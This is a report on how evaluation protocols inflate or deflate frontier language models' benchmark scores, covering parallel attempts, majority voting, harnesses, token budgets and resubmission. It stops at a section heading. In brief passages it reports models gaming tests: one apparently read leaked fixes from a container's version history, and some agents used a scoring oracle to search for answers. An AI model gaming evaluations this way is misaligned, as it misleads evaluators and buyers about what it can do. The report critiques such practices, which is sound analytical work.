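# How evaluation protocol choices inflate reported scores of frontier language models

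## What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, made up of a fixed set of tasks and a rule that turns a system's answers into a number. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, a research community takes a benchmark to represent a task or ability and uses it to compare models. This report is about large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text, and in particular "frontier" models, the most capable of their time. Developers publish benchmark scores when they launch a model, companies consult them before they buy, and regulators use them to help decide which models pose systemic risks under the European Union's AI Act. The headline score is the single figure that a developer puts in its announcement or comparison table.

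GPQA Diamond is a simple benchmark. It has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and the score is the percentage that the model answers correctly. Even so, the same model can get different scores. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of developers, tested the same model 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not trace it further because evaluators often do not publish their settings.

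Those settings are part of the evaluation protocol, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) defines as "the full set of operational procedures carried out during an evaluation". In practice, the protocol covers everything about a test run except the model, including how many attempts the model gets, how much text it may write, which tools it has, which version of the test it takes, and how the evaluator marks the answers. A score describes how a model performs under a particular protocol, much as a fuel-consumption figure describes how a car performs on a particular driving cycle. Cars have official driving cycles, but consistent practices for AI evaluation are "only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US standards agency published in January 2026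 to invite comments on draft guidance.

### SWE-bench Verified

Many disputes about protocols concern programming benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified is the best known of these. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss shared code. A user reports a bug there (an "issue"), and a developer eventually writes a fix and adds it along with tests. SWE-bench collects such solved issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It has to find the fault and edit the files, and its set of edits is called a patch.

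Tests that the model cannot see then determine whether the patch works. Some fail on the old code and pass only once the issue is fixed. Others already passed and must still pass, to show that the patch has broken nothing else. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks that a system solves. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks to create the Verified version, with three people on each task. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators kept 500 that looked fair.

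A language model cannot open a file or run a program by itself. It needs a harness (also called a scaffold), the software that gives the model its prompt and tools, carries out its commands, keeps track of the work and determines when the run ends. An evaluation of an AI agent therefore measures the harness and model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

### Where the choices enter

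In a post for its Gradient Updates newsletter, Epoch AI examined each stage of a benchmark run for choices that can change the result. Some are part of the test setup: prompt and sampling settings, the harness, the execution environment, and scoring. The rest involve the chain of services through which the evaluator reaches the model.

Prompts and sampling settings have the smallest effect on scores, at least for recent models on simple tests. Four common code libraries each word the GPQA Diamond prompt differently. Their default temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, is 0 in one library, 0.5 in two and 1 in another. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, that spread is not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as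 much.

The harness had the largest effect of any choice in the set-up. On SWE-bench Verified, switching only the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. An evaluator can compare models by running them all in the same plain harness, but measuring how far the best systems have come requires products such as Claude Code, which makes the scores somewhat less comparable.

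A coding agent also needs a computer to work on, usually a container, which is an isolated environment with its own memory and processing limits. Epoch rates the effect of this environment on scores as moderate. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of technical command-line tasks, with one Claude model and one harness under six resource settings. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks under the strictest limits and 2.1% at three times the recommended resources. The score difference between these settings was within the noise, since most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose faster than the errors fell because the agents began to use the extra resources, and with no cap it was 6 points higher than under the strictest limits. On one statistics task, some models start by installing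 a large set of data-science packages, which works with plenty of memory but crashes the container under tight limits before they write any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need little memory, so the resource limits affect which approach succeeds. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, five times the baseline added only 1.54 points.

A poorly configured test environment can also reveal the answers. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger rivals on SWE-bench. Apparently, the container still held each project's full version history, including the later fixes, and the model read them. The protocol in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* deletes that history and cuts off network access. Epoch also leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run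 reliably on its machines. The same omission would have lowered GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

Scoring software for GPQA Diamond typically searches the model's reply for a set phrase such as "Answer: C", so a right answer in the wrong format gets no credit. For this reason, three older models scored between 13% and 15% in Epoch's runs, below the 25% expected from blind guessing. Other benchmarks use a second language model to grade replies. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, a second model plays the customer, and the choice of that model can also shift the score.

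The way evaluators access a model can also affect its score. They usually use an API, and even the type of API can matter. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own API and the standard one. The problem is worst for open models, which many companies offer as a service because anyone may download them. Epoch ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, four times each, with everything else kept constant, and every model's scores differed by provider. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with some of its 15 providers and below 40% with others, according to The Decoder's reading of Epoch's chart.

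Most of the causes have nothing to do with the model's knowledge of science. Some providers refused requests because of rate limits. Others returned empty or cut-off replies, or allowed shorter answers than they advertised. In one case, the reasoning effort setting was lost between OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and Amazon Bedrock, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels of effort. Epoch also counted requests that still failed after retries as wrong answers, which it does not normally do for its published scores. The spread for GLM-4.6 therefore reflects the reliability of the services at least as much as the quality of the answers. An evaluator who kept retrying failed requests would see a smaller spread, but not every evaluator does so. Epoch also found that providers served newer models noticeably worse than established ones, and demand for scores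 is highest when a model is new. *Token Arena* (2026) found a narrower but still substantial range across 19 services for gpt-oss-120B, with accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, running from 41.5% to 51.0%.

### One attempt or several

A language model's output is partly random, so the same model may solve a task once and fail it the next time. For example, it might solve a task in 60% of independent attempts. Evaluators often run each task repeatedly and then have to decide how to use the results.

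Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, here 60%. Evaluators usually estimate it by averaging several runs, which makes the estimate steadier but does not raise its expected value.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 60% chance of success, four attempts all fail with probability 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, so pass@4 is 97.4%. This is a fair measure when there is a way to identify a correct answer among the attempts, such as unit tests for code.

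Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (2024) proposed it for work such as customer service, where people need the agent to succeed every time. If each attempt independently has a 60% chance of success, pass^4 is 0.6⁴, or 13.0%.

Majority vote, or cons@k, takes the most common answer among k attempts as the final one, so it doesn't require knowing the right answer. If only two answers are possible, a vote of five is correct when at least three attempts are. With independent attempts that are each correct 60% of the time, this happens 68.3% of the time. Voting favors the answer the model gives more often, so if each attempt had a 40% chance of being correct, the same vote would lower the success rate to 31.7%. When many wrong answers are possible, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among different answers.

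These figures apply to a single task, not to a whole benchmark with an average of 60%. A model could get that average by solving six out of ten tasks on every attempt and never solving the other four, in which case more attempts would not change its score.

| Measure | Every task solved in 60% of attempts | 60% of tasks always solved, the rest never |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | 60% |
| pass@4 | 97.4% | 60% |
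| pass^4 | 13.0% | 60% |
| Majority of five, two possible answers | 68.3% | 60% |

Real models fall somewhere between failing the same tasks on every run and failing different tasks each time, and an average score doesn't show where. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the difference matters to anyone who deploys an agent, because they can take targeted precautions against a fixed set of failures but not against failures that change from run to run.

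The standard way to estimate pass@k is to run each task n times, count the c successes, and subtract from 1 the probability that k runs drawn from those n are all failures. The estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Six successes in ten runs give 1 − 1/210, or 99.5%, for pass@4. A common-sense shortcut is to put the observed 60% success rate into the earlier calculation, which gives 97.4%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average, while the longer formula is correct on average for any number of runs.

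### What "inflated" can mean

People may call a score inflated for different reasons. Sometimes the problem is in how scores are compared. For example, a table may list two models' percentages side by side without saying that one model had ten attempts and a tuned harness while the other had neither. Both scores can be accurate and repeatable, but the gap between them is misleading. After its experiments with memory limits, Anthropic advised scepticism about any leaderboard lead of less than 3 points on this kind of test until the set-ups are known to match.

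A score can also mislead when it isn't compared with another, because the people who use the model do not get the system that produced the score. The main SWE-bench leaderboard lists simple agents together with systems that make several attempts and review them, and it has a separate "Bash Only" track for comparing the models themselves. A customer who sends a request once gets one attempt. The extreme case is pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts passes the benchmark's hidden tests, because customers do not have those tests to identify a correct attempt.

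Another complaint is that a score does not measure what its label suggests, even when the comparison is fair and the system is ordinary. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 papers from leading conferences for this. According to figures from that review cited in Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared models. SWE-bench Verified had this problem too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model it tested could reproduce, for some tasks, either the original human fix or specific details of the task description. The score therefore partly reflected memory of the test rather than programming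 skill, and OpenAI stopped reporting it.

Protocol choices can also lower scores. In one task from the original SWE-bench, the model had to fix a program that ignored one of its options. The hidden test required a warning message whose exact wording was not in the task description, so a model could fix the bug and still fail. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the screened version, SWE-bench Verified. Part of that rise could reflect easier tasks, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, most clearly among the easier ones, as expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks. Tight limits on output length have the same effect as impossible tasks, since gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens (fragments of words) to show its full ability on GPQA Diamond, and Epoch had to drop providers that cut it off sooner.

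When a protocol is too restrictive, evaluators can correct it through capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings to measure the best performance the model can reach. But an evaluator who tunes the prompt on the same questions used for the final score will overstate the model's ability, and the International Network counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. How much elicitation is appropriate depends on the purpose. A safety team that wants to know whether a model could carry out a dangerous task needs to measure its best performance, while a buyer mostly needs to know how it usually performs.

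Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts a later outcome outside the test. A test may correctly predict how models will rank on that outcome while greatly overestimating how successful each will be.

*Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that benchmarks rarely give a good estimate of performance on related real-world tasks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that even repaired tests of common sense predicted performance on practical tasks little better than the originals, and mostly ranked models in the same order. Rankings are often more stable than scores. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), changing the software that runs a model often shifted accuracy by several points, but the models stayed in the same order in 19 of 20 combinations of software and benchmark. Models with similar scores can still swap places.

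A benchmark's ranking of models can also hold for outcomes outside the test. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests how well models forecast the effects of changes in a company, compared its ranking of 12 models with their ranking on real changes and found a rank correlation of 0.92. With so few models the uncertainty is large, and the 95% interval reaches down to 0.50. Rank correlation also ignores the level of the scores, so it would still be 0.92 if every model's benchmark score were halved.

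## Parallel attempts: Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it published two scores on SWE-bench Verified, 77.2% and 82.0%. To get the higher score, it let the model try each task several times and then chose one attempt to submit. On launch day, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the model had set an industry record with 82%. R&D World gave both figures and noted that the 82.0%, marked with an asterisk in Anthropic's chart, came from parallel attempts.

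### How Anthropic got two scores

Anthropic described both procedures in a methodology note at the end of its announcement. For the 77.2% score, the model worked in a simple harness with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files by replacing text. Anthropic ran all 500 tasks 10 times and averaged the results, so this score estimates pass@1. Anthropic said this set-up used "no test-time compute", by which it evidently meant no parallel attempts. The model still had a thinking budget of 200,000 tokens, and thinking also uses test-time compute, which is the computation a model does while answering.

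For the 82.0% score, which Anthropic called a "high compute" result, the model made several parallel attempts at each task, each producing a patch. Anthropic then ran the project's existing tests and discarded every patch that broke one, a step it compared to the filtering in Agentless, a 2024 coding system by Xia and colleagues. An internal scoring model chose the best of the remaining patches. Neither step used the hidden tests. Anthropic did not say how many attempts the model made.

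The filter catches only patches that break existing tests, so an empty patch would pass it without fixing the bug. The scoring model therefore had the harder task of distinguishing real fixes from patches that broke nothing but left the bug in place. Anthropic does not specify in the note whether the model had any information beyond the issue and the code.

Anthropic also measured the 77.2% with two sentences added to the prompt. They told the model to use its tools as much as possible, "ideally more than 100 times", and to write its own tests before starting on the problem. Anthropic called this a minor addition and gave no score without it, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. Customers can add the same sentences to their own prompts, although a hundred tool calls use a lot of tokens.

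Anthropic changed more on τ2-bench, the successor to the customer-service test τ-bench. It added text to the airline and telecom instructions to address mistakes Claude was known to make with the standard prompt. If Anthropic found those mistakes on the same tasks it used for the final score, this is the kind of tuning the International Network warns about. Anthropic also changed the prompt of the simulated telecom customer, who had been ending conversations incorrectly. This may well have fixed a fault in the test, but companies that deploy the model cannot change how their customers behave, and the score is harder to compare with scores from the original version.

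Sonnet 4.5 scored 78.2% with a context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) of one million tokens. Anthropic kept the lower 77.2% as its main figure because it had linked the larger configuration to recent faults in its service.

### The mathematics of choosing an attempt

A system that submits one of k attempts can only succeed if at least one of them is correct. Its score is therefore

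score = pass@k × s

where s is the chance that the selector picks a correct attempt when there is one. For a whole benchmark, s is the share of tasks on which the selector chose correctly, out of all the tasks with at least one correct attempt.

Suppose again that a model solves a task in 60% of independent attempts, so that pass@4 is 97.4%. A selector that picks one of the four attempts at random succeeds 60% of the time, the same as a single attempt. This corresponds to an s of 61.6%. If s rises to 80%, the system succeeds 78.0% of the time. It reaches 97.4% only if the selector always picks a correct attempt when there is one.

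Suppose we add a filter like Anthropic's to the same example, and that 60% of attempts are correct, 20% break an existing test, and 20% break nothing but leave the bug unfixed. After the filter, 60 out of every 80 surviving patches are correct. Choosing at random among the survivors of four attempts then succeeds 74.9% of the time, slightly less than 75% because all four attempts occasionally break a test. With a hundred attempts the figure is 75.0%, while pass@100 is practically 100%. Beyond a few attempts, this system can only improve with a better selector. More attempts can even hurt a system whose scoring model rates some wrong patches highly, since a larger pool is more likely to contain one.

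Because s cannot be greater than 1, pass@k is a ceiling on the score. Reaching that ceiling on SWE-bench would require the hidden tests, which don't yet exist for a new bug. A programmer can still improve the selector by running the project's existing tests, writing new ones and reading the patches, but these steps won't make it perfect.

Some users do have a way to check answers automatically. A mathematician can ask for a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and keep whichever of a hundred attempts the checker accepts. For that mathematician, pass@100 is a realistic measure of what the model can do, though they pay for all hundred attempts.

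Anthropic published neither k nor pass@k, so its two scores are not enough to determine how good the selector was. They show only that pass@k was at least 82.0%, within measurement noise. The table gives calculations for three possible values, assuming each parallel attempt was as good on average as the attempts behind the 77.2%.

| If pass@k was | s with a random choice | s needed to score 82.0% | Share of the possible gain achieved |
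|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 90.8% | 96.5% | 62% |
| 90% | 85.8% | 91.1% | 38% |
| 95% | 81.3% | 86.3% | 27% |

The headline score doesn't show how much a better selector could have improved the system. If pass@k was 95%, the system had a correct patch among its attempts for 65 of the tasks it failed. If pass@k was 85%, there were only 15 such tasks, and a better selector would have added little.

### What the extra points cost

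The 4.8-point gain amounts to 24 more solved tasks out of 500. It looks larger when measured by failures, which fell from 22.8% to 18.0%, a relative drop of about 21%. The relative drop is probably the more useful figure for a team that has to find and repair every failure by hand.

The price of this improvement is unknown. Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Sonnet 4.5, but the announcement does not include the number of attempts, the tokens used per attempt, or the cost of running the tests and the scoring model. With k attempts per task, the system makes 500 × (k − 1) more attempts than a single run and solves 24 more tasks, which is about 21 × (k − 1) extra attempts per additional task solved. That would be about 63 if k was 4, and 188 if k was 10.

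Such a ratio might still be acceptable when a bug is expensive and model time is cheap. The attempts can also run at the same time, so they need not take much longer than one. But a buyer would need the figures to decide, and would also want to know whether one longer attempt could do as well for the same money.

### Two earlier disputes

The debate over scores that require large amounts of compute was already under way in December 2024, when OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o3 with results on ARC-AGI-1. In this test, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private tasks with 6 samples per task. With 1,024 samples per task and about 172 times the compute, it scored 87.5%.

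The smaller run used 33.5 million tokens and the larger one 5.7 billion, but both averaged about 56,000 tokens per sample. OpenAI's system therefore used the extra compute to make many more attempts of roughly the same length. ARC Prize listed the number of samples but did not explain how the system turned them into an answer, so s and pass@k are as unclear here as they are for Sonnet 4.5.

The smaller run cost about $27 per task and the larger one $4,560, at the later o3-pro prices that ARC Prize applied to both. The larger run solved about 12 more tasks for roughly $453,000 more, or about $38,000 per additional task solved. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task to solve the same kind of puzzle. Its public leaderboard had a spending limit of $10,000, so only the smaller run, which scored 75.7%, qualified. ARC Prize also required every reported result to include efficiency.

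Even so, ARC Prize did not regard the result as brute force. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year, and ARC Prize argued that no amount of extra compute would have brought GPT-4 to o3's level. The score with only 6 samples supports this, because most of the gain came before the expensive run. However, OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. A large ensemble of low-compute programs from a Kaggle competition had also scored 81% on a separate private set of tasks, so a high score on ARC-AGI-1 did not require a frontier model.

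Two months later, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported that Grok 3 (Think), the company's new reasoning model, had scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, a week after the competition's problems came out. The text labels this score cons@64, meaning a majority vote over 64 attempts. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives 77.3% for Grok 3 without the vote. Critics objected that xAI's chart compared its own majority-vote scores with rival models' scores from single attempts.

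Voting removed about 70% of Grok 3's failures on AIME, far more than Anthropic's selector removed on SWE-bench Verified. Voting suits AIME unusually well because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so correct attempts agree while wrong ones tend to differ. Two correct patches for a bug rarely have the same text, so counting identical patches would help little in choosing one. A coding system needs another way to judge its attempts, such as tests or a scoring model.

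The 93.3% was a valid measure of what Grok 3 could do with 64 tries, but the comparison was flawed. xAI could have avoided this by showing voted scores for every model or single-attempt scores for every model. Readers of the chart could not correct for voting by subtracting a standard amount, because the gain from voting depends on how each model's errors are spread.

### Can anyone buy the parallel system?

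Some people who follow AI progress argue that a benchmark should measure capability regardless of cost. On this view, a score of 82% on SWE-bench Verified matters if no amount of money could have bought it a year earlier, and results that need many attempts today may later need only one. Later results partly support this argument. Agentpedia lists an average of 95.0% over five trials for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. That is well above the score Sonnet 4.5 needed parallel attempts to reach, though benchmark contamination may explain part of the rise. Fable 5 also cost more than three times as much per token as Sonnet 4.5, so a single attempt was not necessarily cheap.

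Safety evaluators have a particular reason to count results that take many attempts. An attacker can try many exploits and see which one works. This selection is nearly perfect, so the attacker's success rate is close to pass@k, and a test of single attempts would understate the danger.

Buyers, by contrast, worry that a headline score will overstate the performance they get. A company that sees a score of 82% and sends each request once might expect 90 failures in 500 tasks like these, but it would get about 114. On this view, a headline score should describe what a customer receives by default, and developers should present anything beyond that as an extra.

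Much of the disagreement is about whether customers could buy the parallel system. In September 2025, Anthropic sold Sonnet 4.5 through its API, its apps and its coding tool Claude Code, but did not announce a product that would make several attempts and choose among them. Customers could have run parallel attempts and filtered them with their own tests, but the scoring model was internal to Anthropic, so they would have had to build the final selection step themselves. For them the 77.2% was the relevant score, and even that required the extra prompt and a large thinking budget. The 82.0% is better read as evidence of what the model could do when Anthropic ran it with its internal scoring model.

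The o3 results were even further from a product, because nobody could buy the system behind either score. OpenAI released a model called o3 in April 2025, but it confirmed to ARC Prize that this was a different version from the one tested in December. Grok 3's vote required no secret software, since anyone with access to the model could ask a question 64 times and count the answers. But xAI offered its users a "Think" button with no mention of a 64-vote setting, and its API was still some weeks away.

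Developers have since begun to sell parallel systems under separate names, which at least lets readers see which system produced which score. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it also introduced Grok 4 Heavy, which uses several agents. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reports that Heavy scored 44.4% on that test of very hard academic questions, compared with 38.6% for Grok 4 with tools.

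OpenAI took the same approach a year later. GPT-5.6 Sol is the main model in the family it launched in July 2026, and "ultra" is a setting that runs four agents in parallel by default. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives the two configurations separate columns on three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench; BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find information on the web; and SEC-Bench Pro, which asks them to demonstrate security flaws in complex software.

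| Benchmark | Sol, one agent | Sol Ultra, four agents | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8% | 91.9% | 28% |
| BrowseComp | 90.4% | 92.2% | 19% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 71.2% | 74.3% | 11% |

Ultra works differently from the system Anthropic used for Sonnet 4.5. According to OpenAI's *Builders guide to GPT‑5.6*, a primary agent assigns parts of the work to subagents, which run in parallel, and then combines their results. The subagents may work on different tasks, so the formula for choosing one of k attempts doesn't describe the gain. The combined answer can be correct even if no subagent found all of it, and the primary agent can also introduce errors when it combines good results.

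By the buyer's standard, the Ultra scores are much more suitable as headline scores than the 82.0% was. At launch, OpenAI offered the setting to Pro and Enterprise subscribers in ChatGPT Work, and to Plus subscribers and above in Codex, its coding tool. Developers could build something similar with a beta feature of the API. OpenAI's cost estimates for these runs include all the agents' tokens, although the estimates come from a simulation and OpenAI warns that real results may vary substantially. However, users have to select and pay for Ultra. Free users of ChatGPT Work and Codex got a smaller model, Terra, which scored 87.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

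The text of the same announcement also mislabels a score. It credits a record 92.2% on BrowseComp to "GPT‑5.6 Sol", but the results table lists that score for Sol Ultra and 90.4% for Sol. The best competing model in the table scored 88%, so the lower figure would still have ranked first, but with a lead of 2.4 points instead of 4.2. For SEC-Bench Pro, the text uses the single-agent score of 71.2%.

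Anthropic's recent announcements put more emphasis on price. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and adds that the model costs up to 30% less per task than Sonnet 5 in Anthropic's own testing. Cost per task is more useful to a buyer than price per token, because models differ in how many tokens they use for the same job. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes another option for customers willing to spend more, a mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price.

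For Fable 5, Anthropic went further towards scoring the product that customers use. Digital Applied (2026) reports that the model's standard scores are averages of five trials at maximum effort and include the effects of its safeguards, which hand some requests to the older model Opus 4.8. This happened in 20.9% of the Terminal-Bench trials, so part of Fable 5's score there comes from Opus 4.8.

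## Token budgets and resubmission: the UK AI Security Institute's seven benchmarks

Besides running several attempts in parallel, an evaluator can spend more computation on a task by letting a single attempt run longer or by letting the model replace an answer it has submitted. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied the latter two methods on seven benchmarks. From the results, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues argue in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) that standard protocols often make the newest models look less capable than they are.

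### How the experiment worked

The main experiment tested six models on five benchmarks. The models were Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. They all ran in the same simple harness. Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro consist of programming tasks. FrontierMath has expert-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam has expert questions from many fields, which the models answered without tools. HealthBench scores replies to medical conversations against physician-written checklists.

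AISI also reused data from two of its cybersecurity tests. One is a set of 71 capture-the-flag puzzles, where the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The other, The Last Ones, is a single simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Ten models had tried the puzzles and five had tried the attack. AISI had always told the models whether they had succeeded, so McFadyen and colleagues left these data out of their comparisons of feedback.

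In the main experiment, each model did five runs of each task under each of two conditions, for a total of about 24,000 runs. A run, which the paper calls a trajectory, is one continuous attempt during which the model may submit many answers.

The token budgets were 5 to 30 million per run in the main experiment, 50 million for the puzzles and up to 100 million for the network attack. These totals include both the tokens the model reads and those it writes. An agent rereads much of its conversation at every step, so a run that uses 10 million tokens contains far less than 10 million tokens of new text.

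A run that long does not fit into a model's context window, which was 200,000 tokens for some of these models. AISI therefore used compaction. Whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the older part.

The models could submit up to 999 answers per run. After each one, a standard message invited the model to improve its answer or start again with a different approach. The run ended if a second model judged three answers in a row to be the same.

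In one condition, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the other, it received oracle feedback on whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. The oracle-feedback runs ended as soon as the model got full marks.

### What larger budgets added

McFadyen and colleagues estimated the usual budget for each benchmark from published evaluations, converting time and step limits into tokens. The table gives the average gain across the six models, with the spread, in percentage points (HealthBench uses its own points).

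| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Enlarged budget | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 ± 10.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | +0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 ± 0.4 |

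The spreads of the two large gains are almost as large as the gains themselves, so each average is a poor guide to any one model's gain. The FrontierMath sample has only 12 tasks, so each is worth 8.3 points and the average gain is less than a task and a half. The newer models may also have seen some of these public problems in training. The result for Humanity's Last Exam is based on more questions, but it took a token budget almost 80 times the usual one.

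The small gains on the programming benchmarks depend heavily on the starting budget. Where the usual budget was a range, McFadyen and colleagues measured from the top of it. For Terminal-Bench, they measured the +1.3 gain from 7.3 million tokens, roughly what the models had used after 3.3 hours. That is the benchmark's longest time limit, but the median is 15 minutes, so most tasks would normally get far fewer tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a blog post on the same research, measures from 1 million tokens instead and reports a gain of about 25% on the two programming benchmarks by 10 million.

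In the cybersecurity puzzles, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* had reported in March 2026 that the models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points, so each further gain took twice as many tokens as the one before. For the network attack, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern with no plateau. McFadyen and colleagues, who had data on newer models, saw two of the five models level off. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, probably could not get any further, while Mythos Preview, the newest, had already completed most of the steps.

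Readers of other evaluations often cannot tell where a score lies on such a curve. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including developers' announcements, papers and leaderboards, and found that 69% did not report a token limit and 46% did not report how many answers a model could submit.

### Submitting again

The table below shows how much the share of solved tasks rose between the first submission and the end of the run. On HealthBench, "solved" means scoring at least 0.38, the median.

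| Benchmark | Without feedback | With oracle feedback | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +5.3 | +7.5 | +6.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +8.4 | +12.4 | +10.4 |
| HealthBench | +12.7 | +15.7 | +14.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +12.7 | +16.0 | +14.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +9.3 | +25.2 | +17.3 |

The gains from resubmission overlap with the gains from larger budgets, so the two should not be added together. On SWE-Bench Pro, the models solved about 53% of tasks with their first submission and about 67% by the end, but nearly all of that rise came within the first 16 million tokens and so is not part of the +0.3 from the larger budget. AISI's score at the "usual budget" therefore comes from a more generous protocol than usual, since every source in the survey that stated a limit on submissions allowed only one per attempt.

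Oracle feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam. The models got about 24% of the questions right at first, then reached about 50% with feedback and about 33% without it. AISI had removed the multiple-choice questions, where a model could have tried every option, but a model told that its answer is wrong can still rule it out and try the next most likely one. Without feedback, 98% of runs ended when the model settled on an answer and repeated it. Feedback also had a statistically significant but much smaller effect on SWE-Bench Pro. On the other three benchmarks, the difference could be due to chance.

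Users with a test suite or a proof checker can provide this feedback, but someone who asks an expert-level question about history or chemistry usually can't. The biggest gain in the table therefore came on the benchmark where oracle feedback is least realistic. McFadyen and colleagues similarly say that such feedback suits tasks with an external way to check answers.

An agent may also use an oracle to search for the answer instead of checking its work. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gave agents an oracle that scored their submissions against the test labels. It flagged 4.4% of 4,800 runs as likely searches of this kind, and on a task that involved estimating galaxy distances, some runs called the oracle up to 111 times. Excluding the flagged runs lowered Qwen-122B's score only from 0.923 to 0.922, compared with 0.822 without the oracle. It lowered Step-3.7-Flash's score from 0.889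 to 0.878, which removed nearly half of the model's gain over its score of 0.865 without the oracle.

### Credit for abandoned answers

AISI counted a run as solved if any submission in it was correct, even in the condition without feedback. This amounts to pass@k applied to the answers within one run. Suppose the right answer is 15, and a model submits 12, then 15, and finally settles on 18. The run counts as solved, although the model rejected 15 and a user would have received 18.

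The same rule applies to the curves of score against token budget. For each run, McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first submitted a correct answer. The score at a budget of t tokens is the share of runs with a correct submission by that point. A run keeps its credit even if the model later changes its answer to a wrong one, so the curve cannot fall.

In a footnote, McFadyen and colleagues report also scoring the runs without feedback on only the first or last submission, which they call arguably closer to real use. This lowered scores on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. It made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that reached a correct patch kept it. The SWE-Bench Pro result can only hold for the last submission, since counting the first would remove the 12.7 points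 that resubmission had added.

The gains without feedback are therefore close to what a user would get on SWE-Bench Pro and too high on most of the other benchmarks, though the footnote gives no figures. It mentions a small pilot in which a language model chose among the submissions and recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks. It also reports that the findings on longer runs and parallel runs held under all three ways of scoring.

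### One long run or ten short ones

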